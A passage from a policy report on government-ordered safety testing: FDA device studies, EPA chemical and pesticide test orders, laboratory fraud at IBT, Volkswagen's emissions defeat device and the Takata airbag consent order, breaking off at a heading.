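Post-approval studies avoid most of these problems, and companies usually finish them eventually. *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Rathi, Krumholz and colleagues, 2020) tracked 204 studies of 28 devices that FDA approved in 2010 and 2011. By January 2020, companies had completed 25 of the 33 studies that FDA required (76%). The completion rate for the other 171 was 51%. This is some evidence that a legal duty helps, but the other studies include work by independent researchers, who may have had less money. Device makers also completed a much higher share of their required studies than drug companies did, though the device makers had longer to finish.

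Even a completed study may provide little information. *Assessing the Safety and Effectiveness of Devices* (Reynolds et al., 2014) examined 223 post-approval studies that FDA ordered from 2005 through 2011. The median study needed only 350 patients. A study of that size has a 97% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in 100, but only about a 30% chance if the harm affects one in 1,000. In addition, only 7% of the post-approval studies in GAO's review randomly assigned patients to treatments.

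Many studies also started late. FDA often approved a device without a study protocol in place, and agreeing on one then took a median of 180 days. Enrollment caused further delays, as it did in studies of drugs already on sale. FDA has suggested that companies hire a recruiter or cut the price of the device for participants. As of 2014, it had never sent a warning letter or imposed a penalty over a post-approval study.

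Even so, the findings were often useful. FDA requested a label change after 31 of the completed studies (53%), nearly the same share as for drugs. But doctors may have trouble finding the results. In the group that Rathi and colleagues followed, 113 studies were complete, including some that FDA had not required, and researchers had publicly reported final results for only 75 of them. Evidence on children is especially limited. Fewer than half of the high-risk devices approved for them from 2016 to 2021 had a required study that enrolled children, and companies had completed only one such study, according to *High-risk Therapeutic Devices Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

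The quality of section 522 studies is harder to judge. Health Law Advisor's *Unpacking Averages*, a lawyer's July 2024 analysis of FDA's database, found that the database did not give the number of patients in a study or the date the study ended.

### Surveillance that does not depend on the maker

FDA now makes little use of section 522. FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* listed 21 active orders in June 2026 and marked 12 of them as delayed. Three of the delayed orders, from 2019 to 2021, require makers of duodenoscopes to sample the instruments and test the samples for bacteria. Duodenoscopes are flexible tubes that doctors pass through the mouth to examine the small intestine, and they have spread infections between patients.

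Registries may be a better way to collect the data. A registry records every patient who has a certain procedure, so a company doesn't need to recruit its own patients. Two medical societies have run one for heart valves since 2012, and many required studies of heart devices now use registries. In August 2026, FDA's list of post-approval studies showed at least 43 as delayed. Only eight of these were for cardiovascular devices, even though such devices are the largest group on the list. Registries are probably part of the reason, but heart devices also tend to come from large companies with experience running trials.

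Congress went further in 2012 and told FDA to build a system that would search health records and insurance claims for signs of harm from devices. Such a system could keep monitoring an implant after its maker had stopped selling it. Progress has been slow. According to GAO's *Medical Devices* (2024), FDA planned to begin with two types of device, including the duodenoscope, by December 2024. It wanted data on at least 10 million patients, but only one of 14 possible data partners had signed up by April 2024.

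Part of the trouble is that health records often don't show which device a patient has. FDA can require companies to put a unique code on each device, but it can't require hospitals to record it. In pilot projects, researchers sometimes had to stop because they couldn't find enough patients with a particular device.

Money is the other obstacle. The system would cost about $8 million a year, and FDA planned to spend $5 million. It asked Congress for another $3 million for fiscal 2024 and did not get it. FDA also proposed using some of the fees that device makers pay for product reviews, as it has been able to do for drug safety since 2002. But it has to negotiate those fees with the industry, which did not agree in the 2022 round.

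## Toxicity tests of chemicals and pesticides

EPA has had a stronger power to order studies from pesticide makers than from makers of industrial chemicals. Makers of drugs and medical devices usually need FDA's permission before they can sell a product, but makers of industrial chemicals mostly did not need permission from any agency. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when EPA began reviewing them in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, and companies could keep selling them untested. A pesticide maker, however, needs a registration from EPA, which the agency can suspend if required data do not arrive.

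### The circular burden in the 1976 law

At first, EPA could require tests of a chemical already on sale only by writing a full regulation, known as a test rule. Before writing one, EPA had to find either that the chemical might pose a risk or that it was produced on a large scale with large-scale exposure, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005).

EPA often lacked the data for any such finding. In 1998 it looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. Only about 7% had results for all six basic measures of toxicity and environmental behavior, and 43% had none. EPA knew even less about lower-volume chemicals.

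James Jones, who led EPA's chemicals office, told Congress in 2015 that "you need to know something before you compel it." *Brief of Environmental Defense Fund and National Wildlife Federation as Amici Curiae* (Liskow, Parts and Murphy, 2023) quotes him and a Senate report that called the problem a "Catch-22". The brief supported EPA in a lawsuit, but officials and members of Congress had made the same complaint for decades.

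However, the law never required EPA to prove harm. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for inferring that exposure occurred. The rulemaking process was probably at least as big an obstacle as the findings EPA had to make. EPA had to publish a proposal, take comments, and be ready to defend the rule in court under a stricter standard of evidence than applies to most regulations.

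Seven years after the Act passed, EPA had not finished a single test rule. Its officials later told GAO that a rule could take two to ten years, not counting the testing itself. By 1991, EPA had complete test data on only 22 chemicals. By 2005, it had required tests of fewer than 200 of the original 62,000. Liskow and colleagues count 18 test rules in 46 years, which is compatible with GAO's figure for 2005 because one rule can cover many chemicals.

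EPA tried to avoid rulemaking by negotiating voluntary tests with companies, but a federal court ruled in 1984 that it could not substitute such deals for rules. In 1986 EPA replaced these deals with enforceable consent agreements, which covered about 60 chemicals by 2005. Testing under the agreements usually started within a year. EPA formally decided not to require tests of about 250 other chemicals. In some of those cases, companies or others had supplied the data after EPA started proceedings, so counting only finished rules understates what the threat of a rule achieved.

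The Act also gave companies a reason not to test voluntarily, because a company that found evidence of a substantial risk had to notify EPA immediately. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty like this can discourage testing. GAO found that companies generally didn't test new chemicals before submitting them for review, though the cost of testing alone could explain this.

Some companies abandoned new chemicals when EPA asked for tests, much as device makers dropped products that FDA had ordered them to study. An EPA official told GAO that companies were unsure they would recover the cost of testing. By 2005 companies had withdrawn more than 1,600 of the 32,000 new chemicals they had submitted, though not always because of testing.

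### Orders without rulemaking

Congress rewrote the Act in June 2016. EPA can now require tests through an order, without notifying the companies in advance. If it needs the data for a formal risk evaluation, it no longer has to make a finding about risk or exposure first. It must still determine that the data are necessary and publish a statement explaining why. Outside risk evaluations and a few other listed purposes, EPA still has to make findings like those in the 1976 law.

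EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* covers 15 chemicals. EPA issued the first order in March 2020, for a pigment used in car paint. The January 2021 orders covered nine more chemicals and mostly required tests on aquatic animals and measurements of workers' exposure. The follow-up orders of March 2022 covered consumers' exposure and harm to wildlife, according to EPA (2022). Between June 2022 and October 2024, EPA ordered tests of the remaining five chemicals, all of them PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated compounds.

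The reform has not increased the number of chemicals that companies must test. Under it, they have had to test fifteen in ten years, or 1.5 a year, whereas the old procedure, though slow, covered up to seven a year between 1976 and 2005. These counts don't reflect how much testing each chemical received, but they suggest that rulemaking was not the only thing holding EPA back. Whichever legal form it uses, the agency has to work out what is already known about each chemical, choose suitable test methods, and identify the companies responsible.

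### The Vinyl Institute ruling

The first court ruling on one of the new orders came in July 2024. It concerned 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid that companies use to make plastics and other chemicals. EPA had a 1979 study in which the chemical was toxic to chick embryos when injected into eggs, and federal monitoring had found it in water and soil where birds could encounter it. But EPA had no data on what long-term exposure does to birds, so in March 2022 it ordered seven companies to feed the chemical to northern bobwhite quail and measure the effect on reproduction.

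EPA estimated that the quail test would cost $288,283. It later removed two companies from the order, so the other five would have paid less than $60,000 each. The Vinyl Institute, a trade group that managed the companies' joint response, nevertheless asked a federal appeals court to strike down the order. Liskow and colleagues suspected that the real target was EPA's general power to issue such orders, which is plausible given the low cost of the test.

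The Act requires EPA to support an order with "substantial evidence in the record taken as a whole". In *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. EPA* (Henderson, 2024), the court held that this record includes only what EPA had made public when it issued the order. EPA had spreadsheets listing the studies it had considered, the computer models it had looked at as alternatives to animal tests, and the estimated cost. The companies saw these only after they sued, so the court refused to count them. This table sets out the court's decision on each disputed point.

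| Disputed point | The court's decision |
|---|---|
| How existing data led EPA to require new tests | EPA failed. It discussed the egg study but did not explain why it could not use long-term data on mammals |
| Why the test must use vertebrate animals | EPA failed. It asserted that no alternative would work without saying which ones it had considered |
| Whether EPA must run screening tests first | EPA may assess existing information instead, but its published assessment was inadequate |
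| Why EPA chose an order over a rule or consent agreement | EPA succeeded. Speed is a good enough reason |
| Whether birds encounter the chemical at toxic levels | EPA does not have to show this |
| Whether EPA considered costs and the availability of laboratories | EPA failed. Its cost estimate was not public, and it had not considered laboratories at all |

The court vacated the order and sent the matter back to EPA. It also refused to admit a consultant's report from the Vinyl Institute, because the institute could have sent it to EPA after receiving the order. Companies have 30 days to submit existing studies that might make a test unnecessary, and they can ask for more time. The institute had not used that option.

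The ruling on exposure matters most for future orders because it confirms that the 2016 law removed the circular burden for chemicals under risk evaluation. Only two of the three judges joined that part of the opinion. EPA lost mainly because it had not published its reasoning. In its court filings, it explained that toxicologists don't apply mammal data to birds because the animals' bodies differ too much, and that one of the computer models predicted harm only to aquatic species. If EPA had included these explanations in the order and checked that laboratories were available, the court would probably have upheld the order.

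Companies have also complained about the tests themselves. Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C® Consortia Management Comments Quoted in Inside EPA Article* (2026) reports objections from a firm that manages testing for groups of chemical companies. All nine of the January 2021 orders told companies to measure skin exposure by wiping workers' hands. According to the firm, nobody had validated the method for that purpose, and some of the equipment was incompatible with the chemicals or not on sale. The firm also warned EPA that a test in sediment would not work for one of the solvents, and a trial run confirmed this. The firm works for the companies, but its examples are specific, and they support Polinsky and Shavell's doubt that regulators know enough to prescribe the right tests.

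### Results so far, and the position in 2026

EPA's list shows that the agency has received and reviewed new studies of the paint pigment and the flame retardant TPP. It accepted existing studies in place of some of the tests it had ordered on TPP and another flame retardant, TBBPA, and rescinded 2022 orders for two solvents. The list probably understates what companies have done, since the testing manager describes other completed work, including emissions tests of a solvent that a manufacturer was already phasing out of its product.

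EPA has issued no new orders since the PFAS order of October 2024, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). Prero, Culleen and colleagues' *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report* notes that EPA had projected about 14 a year for fiscal 2024 through 2026. The change of administration in January 2025 fits the timing better than the Vinyl Institute ruling, which can't be the whole explanation because EPA issued the October 2024 order three months after it. Beveridge & Diamond expects no orders for the next group of high-priority chemicals until companies have submitted their unpublished studies, which are now due in May 2027.

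The October 2024 order concerned 6:2 FTAc, a PFAS of which companies produce 1 million to 20 million pounds a year. EPA said the test results would help it understand more than a hundred similar compounds. *EPA faces suit over 'forever chemicals' test order* (Borst, 2024) reported that a group of companies challenged this order in court too, in December 2024. This is almost certainly the case that the court put on hold in July 2026, which the trade press called the first known test-order case since the Vinyl Institute ruling.

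National Law Review's *EPA Issues Fifth Test Order for a PFAS* (2024) sets out a possible objection to that order. EPA said it had seen only summaries of two 28-day rat studies of 6:2 FTAc because the full reports were unavailable. But an EPA database contained reports, submitted in December 2023, of two 28-day rat studies completed in the same years. If these are the reports EPA said were unavailable, it ordered companies to produce data it already had. The law firm that wrote the commentary also filed the companies' lawsuit, so it had a reason to look for mistakes.

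The results will soon matter for regulation because a court settlement requires EPA to finish ten risk evaluations by December 31, 2026. Seven of them concern chemicals that EPA ordered companies to test. The evaluation of 1,1,2-trichloroethane was originally due in June 2023. By June 2026, EPA had not reissued the quail order, so it will presumably have to judge the risk to birds without the quail study unless the companies ran it anyway.

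### DCPA and the power to suspend a pesticide

EPA can demand new data on a registered pesticide without first finding that it may be dangerous. If the company does not take appropriate steps to supply the data, EPA can suspend the registration. The company can ask for a hearing, but the hearing is mainly about whether it did what EPA required, and it can't argue there that the pesticide is safe. Suspension is a much stronger default consequence than anything EPA had under the 1976 chemicals law, where it first had to establish its right to ask for data.

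The weedkiller DCPA, sold as Dacthal, shows how the power works. Farmers used it on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. In 2013 EPA demanded more than 20 studies from AMVAC Chemical, the only manufacturer. One was a study of how DCPA affects the thyroid in adult animals and in their young before and after birth. Thyroid hormones are essential for brain development. The data were due by January 2016.

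Over the next several years, AMVAC submitted some studies that EPA considered inadequate, and it did not submit the thyroid study at all. EPA waited until April 2022, more than six years after the deadline, to give notice that it intended to suspend the registration. AMVAC delivered the thyroid study that August. Such a study normally takes longer than four months, so the company had probably started it before the notice.

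The suspension is better evidence that the threat works. EPA suspended the registration on August 22, 2023, after a hearing, because AMVAC still owed other data. By November the company had submitted enough for EPA to lift the suspension. EPA had been making requests for ten years, and the suspension ended the dispute in three months, though some of the work must also have begun earlier.

The thyroid study found that DCPA lowered thyroid hormone in fetal rats at doses too small to have the same effect on their mothers. In humans, changes in fetal thyroid hormone are linked to low birth weight, impaired brain development and lower IQ. EPA estimated that pregnant workers who handled DCPA could be exposed to 4 to 20 times the level it considered safe for a fetus. Product labels restricted entry to treated fields for 12 hours, but EPA found that some fields could remain unsafe for 25 days or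 more.

On August 6, 2024, EPA announced an emergency suspension of all DCPA products, its first action of this kind in almost 40 years. AMVAC then agreed to give up its registrations, and EPA canceled them that October.

The ban came two years after EPA received the study. If AMVAC had delivered the study on time and EPA had taken just as long to act, the ban would have come in early 2018, more than six years sooner. AMVAC was responsible for missing the deadline, but EPA could have threatened suspension at any time after that. EPA's delay resembled FDA's failure to fine drug companies, except that EPA eventually used its power and quickly got results.

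### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

A study that a company is ordered to do may also be fraudulent. Chemical and drug companies often pay outside laboratories to run their toxicity tests. In the early 1970s, one of the largest such laboratories in the United States was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, which by some estimates ran more than a third of the country's toxicology tests.

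In 1976 an FDA scientist, Adrian Gross, became suspicious of an IBT rat study of the arthritis drug Naprosyn. The investigation that followed found problems across the laboratory's work. A faulty watering system had soaked cages and contributed to animal deaths. Staff had replaced dead rats without recording it and reported results for tests nobody had run.

The FDA audited 867 IBT studies and found 618 (71%) invalid. EPA and Canadian officials rejected about three-quarters of the studies they audited that supported pesticide registrations. These figures include both careless and faked work. In 1983 a federal jury convicted three former IBT managers and scientists of fraud.

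An invalid study showed neither that a pesticide was safe nor that it was dangerous. EPA generally told manufacturers to repeat the tests and let them keep selling the pesticides in the meantime. This avoided removing safe products because of a laboratory's misconduct, but it exposed the public for years to pesticides that had not been validly tested. Some of the manufacturers had paid for the original tests in good faith.

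Regulators had failed to detect IBT's fake studies for years because they read the final reports and rarely saw the underlying records, and a well-written report of a fake study looks much like a report of a real one.

### What good laboratory practice rules can verify

FDA responded with rules on good laboratory practice, which took effect in 1979. EPA issued its own versions for chemicals and pesticides in 1983. Under these rules, each study needs a written protocol and a named director responsible for the study. The laboratory must record data as it collects them, document any changes, and keep the raw data and tissue samples. Staff who are not working on the study must inspect it and report to management. Government inspectors can then compare the final report with the records.

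These requirements make it hard to repeat what IBT did. An inspector can check how many animals started the study, when each one died, whether the staff gave the planned doses, and whether the figures in the report match the notebooks.

Inspectors following the rules do not check whether a study could have detected the danger. Suppose a chemical causes a rare tumor in 1% of animals at the dose tested. A group of 50 rats has only about a 40% chance of having even one case, however well the laboratory keeps its records. Toxicologists use high doses partly to reduce this problem, but they can still choose an insensitive strain of animal, stop the study too early, or fail to examine the organ that the chemical harms. EPA's test guidelines specify some of these choices, but they were written for all chemicals, so tests that follow them may miss a harm specific to one.

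The main dispute over this limit concerned bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics. In 2005 Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes reviewed 115 published animal studies of the chemical at low doses. Of the 104 studies with government funding, 94 reported significant effects, compared with none of the 11 with industry funding. Vom Saal and Hughes pointed out that some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that responds weakly to estrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A mimics. A laboratory can use such a strain and still comply fully with good laboratory practice.

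The review shows that results differed sharply by funder, but not how much of the gap came from industry studies missing real effects and how much from academic studies reporting false ones. Many of the academic studies were small, and journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds an effect. The industry studies tended to be larger and followed standard guidelines. Vom Saal had also done some of the research that industry disputed.

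### Evidence on company funding

The strongest evidence on funding bias comes from medicine, where there are enough studies to compare. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favorable efficacy results and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions.

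Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them, and better on blinding (keeping patients and investigators from knowing who received which treatment). Companies may get more favorable results by choosing a weak comparison drug or a dose that favors their product, or by not publishing disappointing trials. They may also pick more promising products to test. Study orders are mostly about harms, but the data on harms were too sparse to show whether sponsorship affected those results.

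There is less data on pesticide studies, but the examples are clearer. In 2018 Axel Mie, Christina Rudén and Philippe Grandjean reexamined a company-funded study of whether the insecticide chlorpyrifos harms the developing brain in rats. The laboratory had found no such effect specific to the young. In the raw data, the three researchers found changes in the size of a brain region at every dose. They could do this only because the laboratory had kept detailed records. Good laboratory practice can therefore help outsiders find a bad interpretation, even though it does not prevent one.

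Companies can also withhold a finished study from a regulator. In 2023 Mie and Rudén looked at 35 studies of pesticides' effects on the developing brain that companies had submitted to EPA. The companies had not disclosed nine of them (26%) to European Union regulators when seeking approval for the same pesticides there. Some of the nine contained findings that could have affected the European decisions. The companies may have had different views of what European law required, but not disclosing the studies kept regulators from evaluating them.

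The European Union now makes studies harder to hide. Since March 2021, companies and laboratories have had to notify its food safety authority before starting any study commissioned to support an application. The authority can then ask about any study missing from the application.

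## Vehicle testing: emissions and airbag inflators

A laboratory's records can show that a required test took place as reported, but not whether the product would behave the same way elsewhere. For seven model years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that fully cleaned their exhaust only during an emissions test.

### Testing new cars and customers' cars

A carmaker needs a certificate from EPA before it can sell a new model in the United States, and it runs most of the tests for that certificate itself. Staff put a car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that works like a treadmill. A driver follows a published schedule that gives the speed for every second of the test, while instruments collect the exhaust. The company sends EPA the results, and EPA repeats the test on some models in its own laboratory.

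Carmakers must also test cars that customers have been driving. They recruit owners of cars with at least 10,000 miles on them, and later owners of other cars with more than 50,000, and measure the cars' emissions. If at least half the cars in a group fail and the group's average is at least 30% over the limit, the company must run a larger set of tests, which can lead to a recall. This program can catch emission controls that wear out early, but carmakers run these tests on rollers too, using the same kind of published schedule.

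### How the software recognized a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Diesel engines produce a lot of NOx. Some of the cars caught it in a trap and burned extra fuel to clear the trap. Others sprayed urea solution from a refillable tank into the exhaust. Running either system at full strength all the time would have made the cars more expensive or less convenient to own.

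According to EPA's notice of violation, the engine's software recognized a test by the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. During a test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel barely moves, and the speed follows a known schedule for a known time. As long as the readings fit that pattern, the software used what Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", which ran the emission controls properly. When the readings stopped fitting, it switched to a "road calibration" that weakened the controls.

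The Clean Air Act bans such software, known as a defeat device. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in normal driving. Yacobucci (2015) reported to Congress in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that Volkswagen had admitted to installing the software in nearly half a million US vehicles.

### Three cars on the road

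The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, commissioned the study that exposed the problem. It wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could meet low NOx limits, as the American versions seemed to be doing, and was not looking for fraud. It asked for bids in November 2012, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the emissions research center at West Virginia University that won the contract.

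ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how researchers tested three diesel cars between March and May 2013. They fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on set routes in California, chosen to cover a variety of driving conditions. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars went through standard tests on rollers at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator.

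The two Volkswagens passed in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The limit was 0.07 grams per mile, so the worse car emitted up to about 2.5 grams per mile. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit on the road. That made it hard to blame the routes or the instruments for the Volkswagens' high readings.

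Three cars would be far too small a sample for most of the safety questions regulators ask, but Volkswagen's software was in every car of the affected models, so testing one car in the laboratory and on the road was enough to show that something was wrong. Some difference between the two results was normal. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that he would not be surprised by road emissions three to four times the laboratory level.

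The road tests could not show why the emissions were so high, and regulators took more than a year to find out. The team submitted its report in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and that December it announced a voluntary recall to fix the problems. California regulators then retested the cars and found little improvement. EPA and California used the pending approval of Volkswagen's 2016 diesels as leverage, as regulators do with new drugs, and told the company that they would not certify the cars until it explained the emissions. On September 3, 2015, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to using a defeat device.

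### Why required testing missed it

All of the required tests followed the pattern that the software was written to recognize, so testing more cars, hiring an independent laboratory or inspecting the records more closely would have shown the same passing results. Tests of customers' cars also failed to detect the software, because those cars carried it too.

EPA could have tested the cars on the road, but it had no on-road emissions standard for them. Carder pointed out in 2017 that the United States still had none for cars and other light vehicles. EPA had concentrated its road testing on heavy trucks after seven makers of truck engines settled accusations in 1998 that their software raised NOx emissions on highways. The settlements required the engine makers to support the development of on-road measurement, and West Virginia University did some of the work. Research that regulators required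 of one industry therefore helped build the expertise later used to catch a company in another industry.

### What regulators changed

In September 2015, EPA told carmakers it was adding checks for defeat devices to its own tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. EPA did not tell them exactly what the checks would involve, which makes it much harder to write software that recognizes the checks.

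The new checks soon found another problem. In January 2017 EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of installing undisclosed software in diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups. The West Virginia group also tested both models. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder reported in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars* that 2015 Jeeps emitted 4 to 8 times the NOx limit in city and country driving, and that the Rams reached about 25 times the limit on highways.

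The European Union went further and began requiring road tests for newly approved models in 2017. ICCT reviewed road and laboratory data on diesel cars built before the change and set thresholds above which emissions were "suspicious", meaning that a defeat device was probably present. It found that 85% of the tests government authorities had run on the older of two generations of these cars were over the threshold. A suspicious result does not prove cheating, but it does show that buyers and regulators could learn little about a car's emissions in use from the official laboratory test. Roadside measurements in European cities have since recorded much lower NOx from diesels approved under the road test.

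A road test can still be too narrow. US truck makers had been running road tests on customers' trucks for years, but the rules excluded much low-speed driving, when emission controls work poorly. Johnson, Scora and colleagues used the vehicles' own sensors to estimate NOx emissions from 72 heavy diesel vehicles in California. They found that emissions in use differed greatly from emissions at certification, and that 12 of the vehicles emitted more than three times the standard.

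### The Takata order

Volkswagen's required tests falsely indicated that its cars met emissions limits. The airbag maker Takata had for years given no definite answer about whether its inflators were safe, so the US road-safety regulator put the burden of proof on the company.

An airbag inflator is a metal canister of propellant, which burns in a fraction of a second to fill the bag with gas. Takata used a propellant based on ammonium nitrate. Over years of heat and humidity, moisture gets into the canister and the propellant becomes more porous, so it burns too fast and can burst the canister, throwing metal fragments at the people in the car. These ruptures have killed at least 28 people in the United States and injured more than 400 since 2009, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026).

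All 28 deaths involved inflators without a desiccant, or drying agent. Takata had also made tens of millions of inflators with a desiccant, and carmakers were using some of them to replace recalled parts. Nobody knew whether the drying agent prevented the problem or only postponed it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) normally has to prove a defect before it can force a recall, so a product stays in use if the evidence is unclear. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of November 2015, Takata had to test its airbag inflators that contained a desiccant and show by December 31, 2019, "to NHTSA's satisfaction", that they were safe. If it could not, NHTSA could order a recall without proving a defect, which the order calls a "de facto" defect determination. The deadline for inflators without a desiccant was one year earlier.

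NHTSA said it wanted a deadline because Takata had studied the ruptures for at least eight years without finding a definitive cause, and the agency did not think an indefinite investigation would benefit the public.

This arrangement largely removes the reason to avoid testing. In the earlier numerical example, a firm that skipped its test could keep selling, but Takata would have risked a recall by doing nothing. Its successor later estimated that about 56 million desiccated inflators had gone into US vehicles. If replacing each one cost $50, a recall would cost $2.8 billion, or 14 times the $200 million penalty in the order. Good test results were Takata's best way to avoid that cost.

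The threat of a recall had limits. The 2015 order provided that NHTSA "may" order a recall, so missing the deadline did not trigger one automatically, and Takata could contest the decision. The order also did not specify how safe an inflator had to be or for how many years. And because the order settled a case over past violations, NHTSA could not simply impose the same terms on any manufacturer whose product it had concerns about.

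### Earlier false data, and a bankruptcy

Reversing the burden of proof also gave Takata a stronger motive to report favorable test results, and it had a record of doing so dishonestly. NHTSA found evidence that the company had provided testing reports containing "selective, incomplete, or inaccurate data". An NHTSA fact sheet (2015) states that carmakers had also received such data. Takata later pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, and prosecutors charged three of its executives with falsifying test results, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Will Not Require Automakers to Recall 56M Takata Air Bag Inflators* (2020).

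The order therefore put an independent monitor inside the company for five years. Takata paid the monitor, but NHTSA had the final say over who was chosen. The monitor could read company documents and interview staff, and had to report to NHTSA at least every four months and review the tests. However, the monitor's authority covered only Takata's U.S. activities, and the company could withhold legally privileged documents.

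In June 2017 Takata filed for bankruptcy. Another company bought most of its business, and a successor called TK Global took over its obligations for the inflators. A firm with few assets has little to lose from a recall. *Another Gigantic Takata Airbag Recall Could Be Incoming* (The Truth About Cars, 2019) pointed out that the cost would now fall on the carmakers. A group of them was also paying for the main outside study of the same inflators. Those carmakers had a financial reason to hope for reassuring results, though they also had reason to fear lawsuits if the inflators later killed people.

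### What the tests found

The tests led to a recall well before the deadline. In July 2017 Takata recalled 2.7 million desiccated inflators, and NHTSA (2017) credited the testing it had ordered. The agency knew of no injuries from these inflators, so the order worked as a study order should. Replacing the inflators took longer. Ford and Mazda asked NHTSA to exempt them from the recall, arguing that the defect did not matter for safety, and NHTSA did not refuse until January 2021.

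TK Global (2019) submitted evidence on the remaining inflators, based on more than 28,000 that carmakers had collected from vehicles on the road. It fired some and took others apart to check whether the propellant had lost density, the main sign of aging. Most of the desiccated inflators used a newer propellant that absorbs less moisture. After eight years or more on the road, inflators with this propellant showed none of the decline that had appeared in those with the older type.

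The lack of degradation in these parts was good news, but TK Global acknowledged that it made a future trend hard to extrapolate. The company also tried to age inflators quickly by cycling them through heat and humidity. These tests showed which designs were tougher, but the company found no way to convert hours in a test chamber into years in a car. It based its forecasts on computer models of how moisture moves through an inflator and damages the propellant.

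The outside study had the same problem. Ten carmakers had formed the Independent Testing Coalition, which hired the aerospace company Northrop Grumman because the propellants in rocket motors and airbag inflators age in similar ways. Northrop Grumman (2022) describes the company's first report, from October 2019, and a later update. The company modeled the worst conditions in the country, which were those in the Miami cars with the hottest cabins. It then estimated how long the worst-off 1% of those cars would take to reach a 1% chance that an inflator would rupture when the airbag deployed. Multiplying the two percentages gives 1 in 10,000.

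| | TK Global, 2019 | Northrop Grumman, 2019 | Northrop Grumman, update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Takata's bankruptcy plan, with parts from carmakers | Ten carmakers | The same coalition without Honda |
| Main evidence on the newer propellant | Returned inflators, aging tests and models | Field data covering 6 to 10 years, and a model | 900 more returned inflators of three designs, and a revised model |
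| Conclusion | No unreasonable risk from aging at present | 16 to 17 years to the 1-in-10,000 level | 19 to 21 years to the same level |

The two groups agreed that the inflators were safe for the time being and that somebody should keep checking them, but the groups were not fully independent of each other. For the update, TK Global, Takata's successor, stored the inflators, maintained the main database and was assigned 825 of the 900 dissections, leaving 75 for Northrop Grumman. Given Takata's history, it is surprising that TK Global was given most of the laboratory work, although a second laboratory did examine a sample.

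TK Global also defined safety narrowly, as the absence of dangerous aging. It reported that propellant degradation had not caused any desiccated inflator to rupture on the road. But in January 2019 a desiccated inflator had exploded in a Honda Odyssey and injured the driver's arm. Honda recalled about 1.2 million vehicles, according to WSVN's *Honda recalls 1.2M more vehicles with dangerous air bags*, and attributed the explosion to moisture that got into the inflator at the factory. TK Global found damaged seals and missing parts in some returned inflators. It saw no sign that these faults had made the propellant dangerous, but its models could not predict their effect.

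### The 2020 decision and the 2026 recalls

In May 2020 NHTSA decided not to require a general recall, though Volkswagen agreed to recall about 370,000 vehicles with desiccated inflators. NHTSA said it had assessed the test results itself with help from outside experts, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *US Won't Seek Recall of 56M Airbag Inflators*. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, doubted that the agency would follow through. He pointed out that some carmakers had repaired half or fewer of the vehicles in earlier Takata recalls.

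The decision was reasonable on the evidence available. Recalling 56 million inflators that showed no sign of aging would have used up replacement parts and repair time while many older, more dangerous inflators were still on the road. But the decision depended on continued testing, and TK Global expected its money to run out in mid-2021. The order required the company to make its case by a fixed date, but the danger would grow for as long as the cars stayed in use.

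NHTSA opened a new investigation of the unrecalled inflators in September 2021. It covered about 30 million vehicles, according to The Star's *US agency confirms air bag safety probe into 30 million vehicles* (2021). The carmakers continued collecting and testing parts.

In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles with desiccated inflators because this monitoring had found early signs of degradation. None of the inflators had ruptured. Honda's recall covers about 811,000 cars from the 2012 and 2013 model years bought or registered in 14 mostly hot or humid states and territories. Other carmakers are still testing their inflators.

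The Hondas are 13 or 14 years old, younger than the age at which Northrop Grumman expected a 1-in-10,000 risk even in the worst conditions. That forecast may still be right, because Honda acted on early degradation instead of waiting for that level of risk, and the recalled inflators may be of a different design. But the recall shows that "safe" in 2019 meant safe only for some years. Continued monitoring gave the two companies time to act before anyone was hurt, although Toyota does not expect to have replacement parts until early 2027.

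### The Health Effects Institute

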